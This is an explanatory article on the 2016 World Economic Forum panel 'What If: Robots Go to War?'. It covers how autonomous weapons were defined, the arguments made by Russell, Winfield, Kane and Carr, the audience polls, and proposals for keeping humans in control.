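# "What If: Robots Go to War?": the 2016 Davos panel on autonomous weapons

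## What was the Davos session, and what did it mean by autonomous weapons?

"What If: Robots Go to War?" was a public panel on autonomous weapons at the 2016 annual meeting of the World Economic Forum, which brings business leaders, politicians and academics to Davos, Switzerland, each January. The Forum developed the session with TIME magazine. It began at 3 p.m. on Thursday 21 January and lasted an hour. It was shown on television and webcast live, with an accompanying audience poll. The speakers used "autonomous weapon" to mean one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments had been discussing such weapons at the United Nations for less than two years and had not yet agreed on a definition or rules.

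The World Economic Forum's programme entry, *What If* (2016), lists five people. Stuart Russell was a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence. Alan Winfield was professor of robot ethics at the University of the West of England. Angela Kane, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs from 2012 to 2015, was a senior fellow at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Sir Roger Carr was chairman of BAE Systems, the British arms and aerospace manufacturer, though the entry gives no post for him. Michael Duffy, TIME's deputy managing editor, presumably moderated, since accounts of the discussion list four panellists and leave him out.

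### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Russell defined autonomous weapons as "weapons that can locate and attack targets without human intervention", according to *Stop killer robots before it is too late, scientists tell Davos forum* (Sailhan, 2016), a report for the news agency AFP. Carr described a weapon that identifies and selects a target, adjusts its behaviour if necessary and then fires, all without a human intervening, according to *Experts on killer robots at Davos* (2016), a summary by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban. Requiring a weapon to be able to adjust its behaviour could narrow the class a good deal, because many simple devices detect something and go off, but far fewer change what they are doing in response to it.

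Kane pointed out that no formal definition existed, and advised states not to spend too much time looking for one. The ICRC (2014), the Red Cross committee that acts as guardian of the laws of war, had also noted the lack of a definition after a meeting of experts two years before the panel. Working descriptions differed too. UN Geneva's *States Parties to Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Conclude Discussions* (2015) describes weapons that could attack "without human supervision", whereas Russell spoke of intervention. If an operator watches a weapon choose its targets and does nothing, the weapon has acted without intervention but under supervision.

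Russell (2016), in *Robots in war*, an essay for the Forum's website that week, described an autonomous weapon as an armed drone whose pilot is replaced by something like chess software, which makes its own tactical decisions, with a self-driving car's vision system added so that it can navigate and recognise targets. He was firm that he did not mean remotely piloted drones, which a human operator flies over a video link, choosing the target and launching the missile. Breene (2016), in *What if*, the Forum's preview of the session, had made the same distinction, noting that armed forces already used drones widely and that people controlled them from a distance.

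A remotely piloted aircraft and an autonomous one may look the same. BAE's Taranis, an experimental stealth bomber, was remotely piloted. The week after the panel, an article in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, argued that Taranis could plausibly become autonomous if the British government asked for that. The article also pointed out that a remote pilot depends on a satellite link, which can fail in combat, and that it was unclear whether Taranis would then circle and wait or fly home, or what it would do under attack.

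Specialists usually describe the human role by its place in the "loop" of selecting a target and firing. Human Rights Watch, the New York-based advocacy group, sorted robotic weapons in this way in a 2012 report, as Coronado (2016), in *Experts discuss killer robots in Davos, Switzerland*, recounts. The Conversation's article gives an example of each arrangement:

- With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. The Patriot anti-missile system can pick out a target by rules that people have programmed, but it does not fire until an operator presses a button.
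- With a human on the loop, a person can stop an attack but need not approve it. Phalanx, a ship's gun for shooting down incoming missiles, can work like this. Once the crew has switched it on, it selects and engages targets by itself, offers the operator an abort button, and fires if nobody uses it.
- With a human off the loop, a person can do neither. A mine needs no confirmation, and no one can call off the explosion. Confederate forces used mines on land and at sea in the American Civil War, so weapons of this sort are more than 150 years old.

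Read literally, Russell's short definition covers Phalanx, which navies already had, and perhaps some mines. But when states met again in Geneva in April 2016, they generally agreed that lethal autonomous weapons did not exist yet, as Kane recalled in the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). Diplomats evidently meant something narrower, a machine with more discretion than a gun that shoots at fast objects approaching a ship.

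The narrower idea can be made more precise by asking who writes the targeting rules. An article in The Conversation pointed out that "in", "on" and "off the loop" describe only the moment of firing. Nobody approves the explosion of an anti-tank mine, but people decided beforehand what would set it off. A machine that worked out for itself whom to attack, and where, would be different, even if its firing mechanism were no more automatic than the mine's. The article took this to be the machine that Carr objected to. If so, he and Russell could both condemn "autonomous weapons" while meaning slightly different weapons.

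### The debate before Davos

The phrase "killer robots" comes from the campaigners. Representatives of seven non-governmental organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in New York in October 2012 and launched it in London on 23 April 2013. The campaign's launch statement, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), called for a treaty and national laws to ban developing, producing and using the weapons. Human Rights Watch provided the first coordinator, Mary Wareham. Several member groups had worked on the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, and on the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which, like the proposed ban, was pre-emptive. Kane shared much of the campaigners' concern, but wrote in 2018 that she had always regretted the name because it tied all the useful work that robots do to the *Terminator* films.

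Diplomats discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), an umbrella treaty in force since 1983. It has five protocols that ban or restrict particular kinds of weapon, and its members can negotiate new ones. They decide by consensus, so a single objecting state can block a decision. In 2013, after a report by the UN special rapporteur Christof Heyns, the members agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts, according to *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*, by the UN disarmament office (UNODA). The first meeting, in May 2014, drew 87 states, and the second, in April 2015, drew 90, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016). States gave their views at both but settled nothing of substance. A third meeting was due in April 2016, less than three months after Davos.

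Two of the panellists had contributed to the 2015 meeting of these talks. Kane sent a video message as High Representative, and Russell briefed the delegates there as an outside expert.

Russell was also behind the open letter that had made the subject famous. Researchers released it on 28 July 2015 at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires, calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015) credits Russell with the idea. He announced the letter with Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Australia. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, helped to organise it, as the institute's co-founder Tegmark (2015) confirmed in *Open letter on AI weapons*.

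The text, still online as the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), defines the weapons much as Russell did at Davos and gives the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet certain criteria and kills them. The definition excludes cruise missiles, and drones for which humans make all the targeting decisions. The demand is worded more narrowly than the definition. "Offensive" seems to exempt defensive guns such as Phalanx. "Meaningful human control" is a standard for how much human judgement an attack requires, and states disagreed at the time about what it meant.

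By 15 January 2016, six days before the panel, 3,037 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people had signed, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015). Sailhan put the number at "some 1,000", which was far too low by then. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk drew most of the headlines. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind, may matter more to the argument about weapons, because he and the 21 members of his staff who signed with him could have built the technology.

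Some of this had come up at Davos before. On 22 January 2015, Russell and Kenneth Roth, then head of Human Rights Watch, sat on a panel about how AI and smart sensors would change daily life, which the Forum has kept online as *A Brave New World?* (World Economic Forum, 2015). According to *Artificial intelligence future wows Davos elite* (Carter, 2015), much of the talk concerned robots that do the laundry, software that marks homework and cars that park themselves. But Roth asked how a machine would judge whether a child stumbling towards the front line was lost or was a suicide bomber. Russell predicted that a human fighter on a battlefield with such machines would survive for about ten seconds. A full hour on the weapons alone, with an arms manufacturer on the stage, seems to have been new in 2016.

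### Who was building them

The most widely repeated figures from the session came from Carr, who said that some 40 countries were working on autonomous weapons and spoke of a potential market of $20 billion. The number of countries is well attested. The Next Web's *40 countries are working on killer robots and there’s no law* (2016) used it in a headline the same day, and added that Carr considered the United States the leader. The market figure is less certain. The Campaign and TechNewsWorld's *Panel* both give $20 billion, but TechNewsWorld also drew on the Campaign for other facts and may not be an independent source. The Christian Science Monitor's *Saving humanity from killer robots starts today, say scientists* printed $40 billion, probably a slip caused by the 40 countries in the same sentence.

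The Campaign did not adopt Carr's figure of 40 countries, though it had reason to welcome a large number. Its own list had at least six states that were researching, developing or testing autonomous weapons: the United States, China, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United Kingdom. It suggested that Carr explain his criteria and name the countries. No account of the session records what he was counting. My guess is that he included every country with a programme for armed drones or partly automated weapons, which would make the figure easier to believe.

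Even the shorter list needs careful reading, because a state can research autonomy without having decided to field a weapon. Britain was on it, although its defence ministry had said in 2013 that it had "no plans to replace skilled military personnel with fully autonomous systems", as quoted in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *2015* (2015). According to Kane's account for the Carnegie Council, no state at the April 2015 Geneva meeting said it was actively pursuing fully autonomous weapons. Only Israel and the United States explicitly kept the option open.

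Russell's essay cites as evidence two programmes of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that were developing components of autonomous weapons. One aimed to build tiny rotorcraft that could fly fast and unaided through cities and inside buildings. The other planned teams of aircraft that could carry out every step of a strike after enemy jamming had cut them off from their commander. Together, these projects supplied much of what an autonomous weapon would need, but neither was a finished weapon. Bolton (2016), in *Delegates at Davos held a meeting about the dangers*, a report for the *Independent*, did not make this distinction and reported that all six states were developing autonomous weapons. He did note that South Korea's sentry guns on the border with the North, which track people automatically, still needed a human order to fire, which puts them in the same class as Patriot.

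### How good the record is

The Forum's page for the session no longer offers playback, but a recording existed in January 2016, when Statewatch, a civil liberties group, linked to one in *World Economic Forum*. Without it, the only record of what the panel said is in written accounts. The Campaign published the fullest one and had an interest in showing agreement on a ban. AFP's report is shorter but quotes the speakers more. The Next Web covered the session the same day, and The Conversation's article is more sceptical than the rest. Coronado, a viewer, paraphrased each speaker in turn about two weeks later.

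Where these accounts overlap, they mostly agree on substance but less often on wording. AFP reports Carr describing an umbilical "link" between man and machine, while The Conversation reports an umbilical "cord". The Campaign attributes a warning that the next 18 months would be critical to Russell, but TechNewsWorld attributes it to Kane. Bolton's article follows the Campaign's account so closely, even in the order of its points, that it does little to confirm it.

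Several published accounts of the session also contain uncorrected errors. Bolton wrote that the Campaign helped organise the panel and wrote the 2015 open letter, but the Forum organised the panel and the Campaign had only welcomed the letter. The Christian Science Monitor called the session the first at Davos to consider the subject, but Russell and Roth had discussed it there a year earlier. The Next Web described Kane as the UN's representative for disarmament after she had left that post. The Campaign's own account dated the session to 21 January 2015 in its first sentence but later called it "the 2016 panel".

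## Why did the speakers think these weapons dangerous, and where did they disagree?

The four speakers all thought autonomous weapons were dangerous, but for different reasons. Russell mainly feared what a few people could do with very large numbers of them. Winfield and Carr objected to letting a machine decide to kill. Kane thought a war that cost one's own side only money would be too easy to continue. They also disagreed about how likely Russell's worst case was and how well the machines would work.

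### Russell's case

Russell started by asking whether the machines could follow the laws of war. Breene explained before the session that these laws require an attack to serve a military purpose, distinguish combatants from civilians, and not harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain. Russell's example, according to Sailhan, was that it is illegal to shoot a pilot who has ejected and is parachuting down, but legal to shoot a paratrooper. Both are enemies in uniform hanging from a parachute, so a machine would have to work out that one is escaping from a wreck and the other is arriving to fight. In his Forum essay, Russell argued that such judgements are much harder than finding and killing someone, and were probably beyond the AI of the time.

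That objection gets weaker as AI improves, but Russell's argument about scalability gets stronger. He calls a weapon scalable if its user can increase its effect just by having more of it. A million Kalashnikov rifles can kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them, and those soldiers need the support of an organisation that amounts to a whole state. On the panel he put the support staff at five million, according to Coronado. A million autonomous weapons would need only a few people to acquire and program them.

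Soldiers are also a check on whoever commands them. A ruler who wants to massacre a city has to persuade or force many people to take part, and some may refuse or let the victims go. Russell points out in his essay that autonomous weapons are well suited to repression because nobody can bribe them or plead with them.

The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars* recounts an example he gave the panel, in which tens of millions of armed hexacopters (small aircraft with six rotors) fly into a city to kill all the men of a certain age. A nuclear bomb cannot choose its victims like this. He said that one person could launch a million hexacopters and that people would have virtually no defence. Swissinfo's *Smart robots divide opinion in Davos* reports a smaller version with armed quadcopters, like the example in the 2015 open letter.

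The following year, Russell said that tiny armed drones cost $20 to $50 each and that one truckload could wipe out a medium-sized city, according to Synced's *AI Global News* (2017). At those prices, a million would cost $20 million to $50 million, less than one new F-35 fighter. That sum excludes the work of storing, charging and launching them, which would probably take more than "a few people", but the attacker would still need far fewer people than an army does.

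Low prices would also make the weapons easier for armed groups to get. In his essay, Russell compared autonomous weapons to biological weapons because both shift power from legitimate states to terrorists and criminal organisations. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, all four panellists agreed that keeping the weapons away from armed groups would be hard, if not impossible. The article in The Conversation objected that developing a swarm to kill civilians is already a war crime. That is true, but the law will not deter a group that intends a massacre, and the group will find the weapons much easier to get if armies are buying them in bulk.

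Russell's last worry was about conflict between states that both have the weapons. When two autonomous systems fight, each has to change its behaviour quickly, because a predictable one loses. This also makes them hard for their own side to predict or control. The military balance between two countries could also change overnight after a software update or a successful hack. A rival may not notice new software at all, though it can see a new fleet coming years ahead. Russell also mentioned the fear of a military "flash crash", an accidental war started by autonomous weapons, much as automated trading can make share prices collapse within minutes.

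### Why he expected strategic arguments to win

Russell told the panel that he opposed the weapons on ethical grounds, but said, "I do not believe ethical arguments will win the day." He expected strategic arguments to succeed instead. His essay suggests one reason. The laws of war include the Martens Clause, which protects people under "the dictates of public conscience" even where no treaty applies. Russell thought the public conscience would be very clear once people had watched videos of robots killing unarmed civilians, but that by then it might be too late. A strategic argument can work sooner. It can also persuade a government that does not care about the victims, because that government may still fear others having the weapons.

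As a precedent, he cited the American decision to give up biological weapons, which he attributed to the risk that "almost anybody" might one day use them. President Nixon announced the decision in 1969, and an international ban followed in 1972. The comparison is good in one respect. The United States had nuclear weapons and very strong conventional forces, so a cheap means of mass killing could only help its weaker enemies, as swarms of cheap drones might.

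The precedent is less convincing in other respects. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that releases them, so American generals gave up little they wanted. Autonomous weapons are useful in ordinary battles, and Russell himself wrote that they would undoubtedly be highly effective. The American example also failed to restrain the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme. The precedent therefore supports a ban on small, mass-produced weapons for killing people more strongly than a ban on all autonomous weapons.

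### Responsibility, mercy and human cost

One of Winfield's two objections concerned moral agency, the capacity to make moral decisions and answer for them. In Coronado's account, Winfield argued that letting a weapon decide whether to fire means "giving the robot moral agency". Winfield said that nobody knew how to build such a machine, and that his fellow scientists regarded even trying as crossing an "ethical red line". The machine would take over a decision it could not understand, and humans would lose responsibility for that decision.

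He also objected on practical grounds, saying that "when you put a robot in a chaotic environment, it behaves chaotically." Engineers can test a robot only in situations they have thought of, and a battle will produce others. Even existing systems have gone wrong in this way. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a study of American attitudes to autonomous weapons, mentions several incidents in which the Patriot air defence system mistook friendly aircraft for enemy missiles. Better engineering could eventually answer this objection, but not the one about moral agency, because a machine that hit only its intended targets would still not be responsible for killing them.

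Although he chaired an arms company, Carr came close to Winfield's first point. He said that autonomous weapons would be "devoid of responsibility" and have no sense of mercy. Coronado quotes him as saying that with the weapons then in use, "there is no anonymity when a person presses the button". Carr also worried about malfunctions, and wanted an "umbilical link" through which a person could stop an attack as well as start one. Swissinfo reported his warning that without human control, people could become the "architects of destruction, but simply observers of the event".

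There are answers to both of his moral points. *Algorithmic Aversion?* notes that some lawyers think programmers and commanders would still be liable if they disregarded the laws of war, much as officers can already be liable for what their soldiers do. But it is hard to blame commanders for killings they could neither foresee nor prevent, and an adaptable weapon would make such killings more likely. A machine would feel no mercy, but it would also feel none of the fear, anger or desire for revenge that soldiers feel.

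Kane worried that war would have "only economic cost, and not a human cost" for a country that sent machines, which would make ending it seem less urgent. Only Coronado reports this argument. According to the same account, Russell ended the session with a similar point, that wars stop when the loss of life becomes too great to justify going on. He did not believe that robots would fight each other and the losing side would then accept the result. Kane's argument is not specific to autonomous weapons, since the pilots of remotely piloted drones are also out of danger. But autonomous weapons could take the effect further, because they would also remove the need to train and pay pilots.

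An audience member asked whether the weapons might deter attacks. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots confirms that the panel rejected the idea, but only Coronado gives the reasons. Winfield said that the weapons would be cheap for rich countries to develop, so those countries could make many and send them abroad. Kane said that using them carried none of the huge risk of using nuclear weapons. In other words, states would be tempted to use these weapons, whereas they keep nuclear ones in reserve. This is plausible for small attacks but hard to reconcile with Russell's scenario. If a swarm could kill most of the men in a city, the threat of one in return might deter an enemy quite well, though it would do much less to deter a terrorist group with no city of its own.

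### Was the swarm realistic, and would it work?

Carr called Russell's swarm "extreme" but, as far as the accounts show, did not say it was impossible. He described an arms trade in which companies build what governments specify and are more heavily regulated than any other industry. Russell's scenario does not depend on such companies. The swarm's parts are small aircraft, cameras and software, all of which have civilian uses, and the people Russell feared would not be buying them from BAE.

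Carr still had a point, because Russell thought the swarm could be built in 18 to 24 months only with funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. No terrorist group has that kind of money. The scenario is more plausible if a state pays for the development and other groups later buy, steal or copy the result. An attack by terrorists would then be less immediate than Russell's timetable suggests, and the decisions of rich states would matter more.

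The disagreement between Winfield and Russell is less clear, because the evidence for it is a few lines in Coronado. They differed slightly about how far the technology could get within a couple of years, though both thought somebody could soon build the weapons, even if they did not work perfectly. Russell added that a group like ISIS, the jihadist organisation that held much of Iraq and Syria at the time, would not care how accurate the weapons were as long as the effect was devastating.

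This does not contradict Winfield's point that robots would blunder in the chaos of a city, because how accurate a weapon has to be depends on what its owner wants from it. An army that tries to obey the law needs a machine that almost never mistakes a civilian for a soldier, but a group that wants to kill as many people as possible does not mind such mistakes. If nine out of ten drones in a swarm of a million crashed or hit nothing, the other 100,000 could still kill 100,000 people.

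Winfield's doubts make the more selective version of the scenario less plausible. Killing all the men of a certain age and sparing everyone else would be technically harder than attacking everybody, because a swarm would have to identify people's age and sex reliably in crowds, smoke and bad light.

### Could the weapons save civilians?

Nobody on the panel made the best-known case for autonomous weapons, which is that they could obey the laws of war. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought they might reduce civilian casualties. He told The Christian Science Monitor in 2015 that a moratorium made sense until machines had outperformed humans "from an ethical perspective", but he thought a permanent ban would waste an opportunity.

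There are good reasons to take seriously the idea that machines could behave better than soldiers in war. A soldier who is unsure whether a figure in a doorway is armed may shoot to save his own life, but a machine can wait because it has no life to protect. It can also carry more sensors than a person and process what they detect much faster. And soldiers do commit atrocities, so machines should be compared with how people actually behave in war.

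Russell gave two replies in his essay. The first was that Arkin assumed machines would be used only where soldiers would have fought anyway. Russell compared this to assuming armies would fire cruise missiles only where they once threw spears. If machines killed half as many civilians per attack but made attacks three times as common, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

Russell's second reply was that it is inconsistent to think the trained soldiers of civilised countries follow the rules so badly that robots would do better, and then to trust dictators and terrorists to leave their robots' "humanitarian setting" at 100%. This reply isn't decisive, because Arkin could accept that dictators will misuse the weapons and still want law-abiding armies to have them. The case for arming those armies would then depend on whether their purchases made the weapons cheaper and easier for everyone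 else to get. If so, careless armies might kill more civilians than careful ones spared. If dictators and terrorists would get the weapons anyway, a ban that only careful armies obeyed could make things worse.

### The poll

Before the session, Justin Worland of TIME and the Forum, in its preview, invited readers to vote, and the panel saw the first results on stage. The poll asked whether people who came under attack would want autonomous weapons to defend them instead of human "sons and daughters". According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 88% of the audience in the room said yes, as did 55% of those who voted from elsewhere. The Next Web reports, without giving a figure, that people were less keen on an enemy sending such weapons after them.

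The panellists dismissed the result as naive. Winfield thought it showed "extraordinary misplaced and misguided confidence in AI systems". A simpler reason to distrust it was that the voters were self-selected. Those outside the room had chosen to vote, and those inside had chosen to attend a Davos session on killer robots. The question was also loaded. It described a war of self-defence and offered a choice between machines and somebody's children. By all accounts, it did not mention remotely piloted weapons, which also keep soldiers out of danger.

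The Open Roboethics Initiative (2015) had surveyed people on that choice a few months earlier. It found that 71% would rather their own country used remotely operated weapons than autonomous ones, and 60% would rather be attacked by remotely operated weapons. Its sample was probably not representative either, but the contrast suggests that much of the Davos result came from the alternatives people were given.

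Larger surveys have found more opposition. Ipsos polled people in 26 countries for the Campaign in December 2018, and Human Rights Watch reported that 61% opposed using autonomous weapons in war while 22% supported it. Opposition ranged from 37% in India to 78% in Turkey, and was 52% in the United States. Two thirds of the opponents said the weapons would cross a moral line, and 54% said they would be unaccountable, roughly the objections Winfield and Carr raised. The Campaign wanted a ban, but the poll question was fairly neutral.

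More recent results are less one-sided. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in nine countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 to 7. A system that destroys enemy units without human intervention received the lowest ratings in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. The question called it a "defense system", so the Davos audience's acceptance of autonomous weapons for defence may have been less unusual than the panel thought. People who believed that AI benefits society were also much more likely to approve, which fits Winfield's remark about confidence in AI and may help to explain the 88%.

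Americans give much more cautious answers when the question mentions human control. In February 2026, 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, according to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). While 21% wanted to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, 49% wanted research without deployment. At the time, the Pentagon was in a public dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let its model be used in fully autonomous weapons. A poll the following month for an advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026), also found support for limits on autonomous weapons.

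Around the time of the panel, the political scientist Michael Horowitz tested how wording affected Americans' support for autonomous weapons. Support was 61% when he described the weapons as protecting American soldiers and working better than the alternatives, but 41% when he described them as offensive and no more effective, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025). Without any such description, 48% were opposed and 38% in favour. In a 2018 Brookings survey, support for developing AI for warfare rose from 30% to 45% if adversaries were already doing so.

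Charli Carpenter argued in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that Horowitz had given people reasons to like the weapons but none to dislike them, such as civilian deaths or robots running out of control. In her own earlier survey, she had asked people to explain their views in their own words. Most supporters wanted to protect their own forces, while opponents tended to give moral reasons. Horowitz replied in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that it would have been strong evidence of opposition if even favourable descriptions had failed to raise support, but support had risen. He is right that opinion can move, but his experiment could not show how far it would move against the weapons.

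Later experiments varied the risk of error, which is closer to what Winfield and Arkin disagreed about. *Algorithmic Aversion?* asked 999 Americans whether a commander should send a remote-controlled or an autonomous drone against insurgents. Most disliked the autonomous one at first, but support rose quickly once they learned that it was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target. Telling them that officers would take responsibility made no clear difference, even though many opponents in the Ipsos poll had objected that the weapons were unaccountable. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues found that people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China responded similarly to information about risk, and that it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

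Some opponents would probably oppose these weapons however few errors they made. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, found that moral conviction was common, though some people's views depended on results, especially on whether civilians would be safer. If machines become more accurate than soldiers, public opposition may therefore shrink just as the weapons become more useful to armies. Russell's argument about scale would still apply, because it does not depend on the machines making mistakes.

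## What limits did the speakers want, and did all four support a ban?

All four speakers wanted people to stay in control of attacks, and Russell, Kane and Winfield also wanted a ban or a treaty. It is unclear whether Carr did. He wanted governments to draw a line, but no account quotes him asking for a treaty. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots nevertheless reported that all the participants agreed on the need to negotiate "a legally-binding instrument" against weapons outside human control.

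Two other viewers described a looser agreement. Coronado concluded that everyone wanted "some sort of ban or regulation". Hackaday's *Warbots* (2016), an article on a website for electronics hobbyists, said the speakers agreed that human operators should oversee the weapons. A treaty, a national law or an order from a defence ministry could each achieve that.

### What each speaker proposed

Russell clearly supported a ban, having already signed the 2015 open letter calling for one. According to the Campaign, he thought the next 18 months to two years would be critical for getting negotiations started. He also hoped governments would give up autonomous weapons as the United States had given up biological ones. The United States acted alone and a treaty followed, so he may have seen national decisions as a useful first step.

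Kane was the most specific about how to proceed. She explained that states could use the CCW to negotiate another protocol, which would bind the states that accepted it. The protocol could require a certain degree of human control instead of imposing a complete ban. She called the pace of the talks since 2014 "glacial" and, according to Sailhan, warned that "it may be too late". She thought part of the problem was that only a few advanced countries were developing the technology and many diplomats did not understand it. She wanted the United States to "take the lead", as France and Germany had been doing in Geneva. This made sense because a treaty would achieve much less without the United States, although, as the leading developer, it also had the most to give up.

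Winfield asked the audience and the public to tell their elected representatives that killer robots were not acceptable to "we the people". This was awkward because most voters in the session's poll had just chosen to be defended by autonomous weapons. Coronado describes him as an advocate of a ban, though no account records what legal form he wanted.

Carr said several times that "a line needs to be drawn", partly because others would probably use the weapons irresponsibly. He complained that the people who decide on legislation did not fully understand the problem, and suggested teaching them about the risks, so he evidently expected some kind of law. His worry about irresponsible users suggests an international law, because a British one would not restrain them. But export controls might also address that worry, and Coronado reports that he agreed with Kane that the industry needed regulation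 to keep the technology from others. The Campaign may have heard him endorse a treaty in remarks that nobody recorded, or it may have inferred his support. I think it more likely inferred it, because reporters would probably have quoted an arms company chairman calling for a treaty.

A new treaty could at least give governments a common test for autonomous weapons, though it might seem unnecessary under existing law. The Next Web reported that all the panellists thought giving a robot the decision to kill would break the existing conventions of war. The Conversation pointed out that new weapons were already subject to legal review under Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. But each government reviews its own weapons, usually in private, and two governments can reach different answers about the same machine.

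### Carr's "umbilical link"

Carr mainly wanted an "umbilical link" between person and machine. A person would decide when to launch the weapon and keep "the ability to stop the process". He called the two equally important. Few weapons literally meet that standard, because nobody can call back a bullet or an artillery shell. He presumably had in mind weapons that keep making decisions after launch.

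His remarks imply three classes of weapon. With remotely controlled weapons, a person presses the button and is responsible for the result. Partly autonomous weapons were already in service, and he accepted them because they worked "without removing responsibility from the individual". He rejected only fully autonomous weapons, which would decide "who to fight, how to fight and where to fight". He called removing the human "fundamentally wrong" and said that BAE and the British government both believed this.

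BAE gave up little by taking this position, since it could go on selling remotely controlled and partly autonomous weapons, and a ban on cheap autonomous swarms might protect the market for expensive aircraft. But Carr had just described a potential market of $20 billion and could have defended it or said nothing, so his view may have been sincere as well as convenient. His remarks are probably most useful as evidence that a large arms manufacturer could accept a rule requiring human control.

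They are less useful as a promise about what BAE would build. Carr said his role was to build equipment to government specifications, not to advocate for it. BAE Systems' *Corporate Responsibility* sets out a code of conduct and four Responsible Trading Principles, but these are general standards for the whole business. Because governments set the specifications, British policy is a better guide to the limits BAE would follow.

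In 2022 Britain said it would be unacceptable for a weapon to find and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". In *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, the British campaign group Article 36 welcomed the acknowledgement of a limit but complained about the lack of detail. Britain used the same test in a 2024 submission to the UN, saying it had no weapons that operated without such involvement or outside human responsibility. The test is looser than Carr's standard, because what counts as appropriate depends on the context, and an officer who sets a weapon's limits before launch might count as involved even if nobody could stop it afterwards.

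### What Taranis would do without its link

An umbilical link needs a working signal, and the question of what BAE's Taranis would do without one had come up in The Conversation's article. If the aircraft loses its satellite link on the way to bomb a radar station, someone must already have given it a rule for what to do, and that rule determines how much control people keep.

If the rule is to return to base, the aircraft kills nobody without a human decision. The operator can no longer steer it, but it does what a cautious operator would have ordered. However, an enemy can defeat it just by jamming the signal.

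The aircraft could instead circle and wait. If the link came back, the operator could look at the target again and decide whether to attack. But the aircraft would be burning fuel over hostile territory, so it would need another rule for when the fuel ran low or somebody shot at it.

A rule that the aircraft may defend itself could allow several responses. Turning away or releasing decoys harms nobody. Shooting down an incoming missile would be much like what Phalanx does, except that no operator could press the abort button. Firing at the people who launched the missile is a bigger step, because the aircraft would be choosing whom to kill. It would then be an autonomous weapon by Russell's definition, even if everybody considered it remotely piloted when it took off.

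The last possibility is that Taranis continues the attack. If the operator had already chosen the radar station, Taranis would resemble a cruise missile, which the 2015 open letter did not seek to ban. A person would have decided to attack but could not cancel if a bus full of civilians stopped beside the station, so half of Carr's link would be gone. If the order had been to destroy any radar in the area, the machine would also choose the target. Armed forces that expect jamming have a strong reason to want this option, and one of the DARPA projects Russell cited was meant to provide it.

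The aircraft could look the same under all four rules. This is a serious difficulty for a treaty, because inspectors could count aircraft but would have to examine software and orders to know how the aircraft would behave. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, some existing weapons can act fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of policy.

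### Who writes the rules and who approves the shot

The officer who chooses the rule for a lost link controls part of what Taranis does, even if that officer is asleep when it attacks. The Conversation's article called this kind of control the "policy loop", meaning the decision about which targeting rules a weapon follows. The "firing loop" is the later step of applying those rules to a particular target. People can be present in either loop and absent from the other:

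| | A person approves or can stop each shot | Nobody can stop the shot |
|---|---|---|
| **People write the targeting rules** | Patriot, Phalanx | Anti-tank mine |
| **The machine writes its own rules** | An AI system that works out whom to attack and asks for approval | Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films |

The article proposed a comprehensive ban on taking people out of the policy loop. It also proposed keeping them in the firing loop where the speed of battle allowed, with exceptions for mines and for defences such as Phalanx.

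That ban would not cover Russell's swarm. In his example, humans "give the instruction to wipe out all males in a certain city", so people write the targeting rule and the machines carry it out. The law already forbids such an attack, but the ban would let states build machines capable of it.

A ban that covered only firing would leave a different gap. A machine could develop its own criteria for who counts as an enemy and give an officer a list of names to approve one by one. If the officer has only a few seconds for each name and no way to check it, the approval means little. In September 2026, witnesses warned the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control as AI takes a larger part in identifying and recommending targets, because AI also leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics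 warn*).

The distinction is harder to apply to weapons that learn. An officer may write the rule "attack enemy tanks", but software trained on thousands of pictures identifies the tanks. If it has learned to classify tractors as tanks, it follows a somewhat different rule from the one the officer wrote.

Carr seems to have wanted people in both the policy loop and the firing loop, which would make his limits stricter than the ban the article proposed. His words about who, how and where to fight concern the policy loop, and his mention of an umbilical link concerns the firing loop.

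### Had the United States banned autonomous weapons?

The United States did not ban the use of autonomous weapons in 2012, although The Next Web reported that it was the only country to have done so, and only for a decade. It placed the claim beside Carr's remarks, whereas Coronado attributes a similar one to Russell.

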